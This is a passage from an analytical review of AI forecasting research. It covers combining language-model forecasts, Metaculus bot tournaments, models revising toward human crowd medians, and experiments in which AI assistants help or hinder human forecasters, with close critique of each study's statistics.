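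Douven tested combinations of actual forecasts. On the 94 questions that resolved after training ended, the median forecast of the 15 models scored 0.343 and the mean forecast scored 0.313. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. The models had no access to news, so averaging had very little information to combine. Their average was no better than chance at ranking the events that happened above those that did not.

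Douven then trained two programs on 160 earlier questions to weight the models. A logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the forecasts, scored 0.241, and a neural network scored 0.264. In the regression, models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights (rank correlation 0.48), while a model's own accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight (−0.08). Nine models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the gain came from differences between the models' errors.

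Staying close to 50% probably explains more of the gain than he acknowledges. Always answering 50% would improve the score from the mean's 0.313 to 0.25, and the regression improved on that by just 0.009. One of his simplest formulas subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a new probability, which always lies between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression.

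There is some evidence that combining models adds more than caution. Both trained programs ranked events better than the plain average did, scoring 0.63 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But the link between a model's independence and its weight needs a larger test, because the correlation of 0.48 across 15 models falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

### Larger teams of bots

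Bot makers have widely adopted pooling. Metaculus surveyed 39 of them, including 29 prize winners, after its autumn 2025 tournament, and 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. The survey does not show that pooling made them win.

In its spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found that bots pooling forecasts scored slightly lower (r = −0.19), and that using several different models was not clearly related to scores. Neither result was significant, with 41 bots in each comparison. The bots' makers also chose their own methods, so the correlations may reflect other differences between the bots.

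Metaculus's tests of team size are more informative, because they combine the same bots in different ways. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the professionals with teams of different numbers of top-ranked bots. The top bot alone had a head-to-head score of −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference between sizes. Larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at around 50 bots.

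The formula predicts the early plateau, since adding a second forecaster of equal quality removes half of the error that pooling can ever remove. Many bots also pool forecasts internally, which leaves less for a team to add. Metaculus's own bots, for example, each combine five runs of one model.

The gap was larger in summer. Wilson reports −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274, so the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 13% more probability than the full field did. Metaculus presumably used separate questions to choose the ten again, so luck should explain little of the ten's advantage.

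The weaker bots very likely made many of the same mistakes, since their weakness alone is not enough to explain such a result. If errors were independent and averaged zero, the mean of 274 forecasts would be worse than the mean of ten good ones only if the typical bot's error variance were more than 27 times that of the good ones. Metaculus combines yes/no forecasts by the median and uses a different score, so this figure is only a guide, but a difference that large is hard to believe. In spring, 65 of the bots were Metaculus's own and used the same prompt, which probably made their errors more alike.

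Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement each other. One bot, nostreambot, already does something similar by taking the median of several leading models' forecasts. It includes Grok because Grok's errors are less correlated with those of the other models. Nostreambot was the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, finishing 11th of 173, but its rank doesn't measure how much Grok contributed.

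## People and models forecasting together

In the second study in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast on the 31 questions from Study 1. They asked each model to revise its own forecasts.

Each model first forecast every question three times, following a long prompt based on Tetlock's advice to forecasters. It answered with a range, and the researchers scored the midpoint. They then gave the model the human median in a second prompt, with a reminder that single forecasters rarely beat crowds but that crowds are sometimes wrong. They used the later, more accurate median, which they recorded within 48 hours of Metaculus revealing it.

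After the models saw the median human forecast, GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, both significant changes. The models changed their forecasts more when their first forecasts were further from the median (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). When the median fell inside a model's range, the range narrowed. These results are consistent with sensible updating, but a program that moved its forecasts a fixed share of the way towards any number it was given would produce similar correlations. The researchers never showed the models a false median, so the study doesn't establish whether the models judged the median to be informative or simply deferred to it.

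In an exploratory analysis, the researchers averaged each model's first forecast with the human median. The averages scored 0.13 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude 2, slightly better than the models' own revisions. The differences were significant (p = .011 and p = .001), but the tests treated three runs on the same question as independent. If the three runs were nearly identical, the t-values would fall from 2.6 and 3.5 to about 1.5 and 2.0, and at most one difference would be borderline significant.

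### Did the models add anything to the crowd?

The preprint omits the human median's own score, which readers need to judge whether a model improves on the median. The journal version gives a figure of 0.12, which is most naturally read as that score, though the sentence is ambiguous. On that reading, the human median alone beat both revised forecasts and both simple averages.

The sentence could also mean that the simple averages scored 0.12, in which case the human median probably scored even better. Averaging two forecasts improves on the mean of their scores by a quarter of the mean squared distance between them. If the human median scored 0.12 or worse, averaging it with Claude 2's forecasts, which scored 0.22, could produce 0.12 only if the two were typically at least about 45 percentage points apart, which is hard to believe.

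An equal average may simply have given the models too much weight. Let w be the model's weight, D the amount by which its Brier score is worse than the crowd's, and g the mean squared distance between their forecasts. The combined score is

crowd's score + wD − w(1 − w)g

For a small w, the score changes by roughly w(D − g), so adding a weaker forecaster helps only if g, its disagreement with the stronger one, is larger than D, the gap between their scores. For GPT-4, D was about 0.05, and the published scores imply a g of about 0.06. The best weight would have been around 8%, and it would have improved the crowd's score by less than 0.001. The estimate for Claude 2 is almost the same. Because the published scores are rounded, the gain could have been larger, but not above about 0.006.

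In Study 2, the models forecast better after seeing the human crowd's median, but their own forecasts added almost nothing to the crowd's accuracy. Judging by their revised scores, the models seem to have moved only a third to two-fifths of the way to that median, when moving nearly all the way would have been best.

Stronger systems have had trouble with the same test. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price on market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, found that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price by August 2026. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Such a strict correction could hide a small real advantage.

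### A model as an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* tested whether language-model assistants help people forecast. On 21 November 2023 the researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded 161 who failed an attention check or never used their assistant, leaving 991. Each participant forecast six quantities for December, including the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean and the rouble's exchange rate.

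Two of the three groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo, which had no internet access. The researchers prompted it to reason like a superforecaster for one group and to be overconfident and neglect base rates for the other. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model instructed not to forecast. Everyone had to send at least one message and could then use the assistant as much as they liked.

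The Brier score doesn't apply to numerical answers, so the researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the true value. They then divided that distance by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question, which let them average scores across questions about migrants, roubles and flights. A score of 1 means the error was as large as that standard deviation, and lower scores are better.

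Some people gave absurdly large answers, which left the groups' averages up to three orders of magnitude apart on some questions. The researchers had preregistered a plan to cap the most extreme 5% of errors at each end in the control group only, but because of these outliers they did so in all three groups. Treating the groups alike is reasonable, but they chose to do it after seeing the data, so the main result is not purely preregistered.

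The control group's average error was 0.89, compared with 0.68 (24% less) for participants using the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 (28% less) for those using the overconfident one. Both improvements were highly significant, but the difference between the two assistants was not significant (p = .391).

### Why did the bad assistant help?

The overconfident assistant should have been the worse of the two, because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, its answers were further from the truth on all six questions.

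| Question | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with overconfident assistant | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Mediterranean migrants | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
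| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
| AI papers published | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |

The question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, made the two assistants look equally useful. The overconfident assistant's group led by 0.63 on that question, which added about 0.105 to its lead in the six-question average. The other five questions combined subtracted about 0.063. In an exploratory analysis that excluded the hash rate question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference (p = .024).

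Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Those with the overconfident assistant were less than half as likely to give an answer that could have been a price, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher. The assistants' own forecasts were about equally wrong, so this group probably did better because fewer of them misunderstood the question. The researchers are unsure why that assistant prevented the confusion more often. They had a plausible reason to drop the question, but they identified that reason only after seeing the results.

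The hash rate isn't the whole explanation, though, because the overconfident assistant's group also did better on the Dow Jones average and on flights. Its error of 0.03 on flights is surprisingly small, given that the model's own forecast was 46% too high. This is probably because a few enormous answers in the control group inflated the unit in which error was measured. With a unit that large, a forecast that is off by half has an error close to zero, and an assistant can help a great deal just by suggesting a number of roughly the right size.

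The researchers' median-based scores, which extreme answers barely affect, fit this explanation. Without the hash rate question, these scores were 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant reduced the average error from 0.67 to 0.47 but made the median-based score almost twice as bad. It seems to have helped people who would otherwise have given extreme answers, while making many of the others less accurate.

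The researchers suggest instead that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people deliberate more. The experiment can't show whether this is right, because the control group's model was both weaker and forbidden to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also concludes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism.

### Skill, difficulty and crowds

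The researchers did not find that AI helped weaker forecasters most, a pattern seen in several other kinds of work, but their test was weak. They classified participants as more or less skilled using their answers to three short yes/no questions and their guesses about how others would answer. The half rated more skilled was not significantly more accurate on the main questions (p = .232), so the classification may have captured little skill. The estimates are also imprecise. The superforecasting assistant reduced error by 0.21 for the less skilled half, and the reduction for the more skilled half could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 to 0.33.

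The assistants' effects did not differ significantly between easy and hard questions either. But only two questions counted as hard, those about migrants and the hash rate. Without the hash rate question, the comparison is between one hard question and four easy ones, which is very little evidence about whether difficulty matters.

The researchers worried that sharing one assistant would push everyone towards the same answer, making errors less likely to cancel. The results for crowds depend on whether the hash rate question is included. With all six questions, the overconfident assistant had the best median-based score, at 0.41, compared with 0.52 for the superforecasting assistant and 0.55 for the control group. Without the hash rate question, the overconfident assistant had the worst score. The researchers conclude that assistance did not consistently harm the crowd's forecasts.

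It's also unclear whether they scored each group's median forecast or took the median of its members' errors. Only the first measures the crowd's accuracy, because it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The overconfident assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, so its users may have shared an error that taking the median would not remove. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the same concern about many people privately consulting one AI system.

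All of these results come from six questions. With 991 participants, the averages for these questions are fairly precise, but the p-values don't measure how well the findings would carry over to other questions. Removing one question changed which assistant looked better.

### The missing comparisons

Every group in the experiment had a model, because the researchers wanted everyone to engage with a chatbot so that the control group wouldn't rush through. They concede that they therefore cannot rule out that assistants make people forecast worse than they would with no model, though they think this unlikely. The design also does not compare a person using a model with the model alone. The researchers reported the assistants' direct forecasts as percentage errors, not on the scale they used for people.

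Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made both comparisons in a small pilot. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three, some with a model and some without, and each person entered individual forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. On the usual Brier scale, the results were:

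| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, weighted by group size, which is only slightly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. Ming emphasises the nine people who did better than every model, and found that they scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. But she sorted participants into styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, so the styles may not have caused the differences in accuracy. The nine people's lead over the models' average was not quite significant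 (p = .06). Some of them may also have seen the market's price, since notes on their work mention asking what the market might be missing. Copying that price would have scored 0.035.

The pilot also provides some evidence about the mechanism, which *AI-Augmented Predictions* left open. Another 30 people used a model that asked questions but withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no model. For them, the model's answer seems to have mattered more than the conversation. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a separate group using a weak model.

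Other researchers have combined separate human and machine judgements, with mixed results. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde tested predictions about business ventures in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026). They found "no evidence of complementarity", as none of the human–model pairs they examined beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not test people and models working together live.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports the opposite for predicting the results of neuroscience studies. The models were more accurate than human experts, but adding a person to a team of models always helped when judgements were weighted by confidence, and sometimes failed to help when they were not. A person could help because the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's. The models were versions of Llama 2,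 however, and people may add less to stronger ones. In medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of physicians and models together diagnosed cases more accurately than groups of either alone.

These results are compatible because, as in Study 2, a weaker partner helps if its errors differ enough from the stronger partner's and the method gives it a suitable weight. Diagnosis and neuroscience also draw on expert knowledge, which most of Ming's participants probably lacked on questions about economics and international relations.

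### How long will people be useful?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* compares forecasting with chess. By its account, people played better than computers until 1994, a person working with a computer could make the key difference for the next ten years, and after 2004 computers were much stronger. If forecasting follows the same course, the benefit of involving a person will be temporary.

Forecasting may now be in the middle period. In Wilson's summer 2026 results, Metaculus's professionals and its best bots were almost level, so D would be close to 0 and combining their forecasts would be worthwhile even if they disagreed only modestly. Forecasts, unlike chess moves, can also be averaged, so a forecaster can give a weaker partner 10% of the weight. People could therefore remain useful for some time after models overtake them, but only while their errors differ enough from the models' errors.

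Good Judgment wants to keep people involved for a different reason. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company argues for superforecasters plus AI, "not one or the other", chiefly because models do best with plentiful data and stable conditions. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, lists geopolitics, policy and emerging technology among the hard cases, where "the question itself is often half the battle". Good Judgment always includes people in its work for clients, and uses AI for tasks such as writing questions and reports.

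Good Judgment's best example concerns US interest rates. It says the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on Federal Reserve decisions and found that it did no worse than the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. A forecaster who mainly follows the market can't correct it, which is a sensible argument for an independent human view. But the superforecasters' advantage here was tiny, since a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.006.

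Hatch proposes a contest in which superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions with the same information. This would test the claim that people are better on hard questions. The contest would need a third team of people using AI to test the combination that Good Judgment recommends.

Alexander reports that experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, the kind he wants tested. They expected it to improve gradually.

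Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires, which is a reason to involve people even when they don't improve accuracy. He cites research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. Someone who simply asks a model for a probability misses this benefit. An assistant that withholds its answer might preserve more of it, but people may not want one. Participants in Ming's pilot who used such a model rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.
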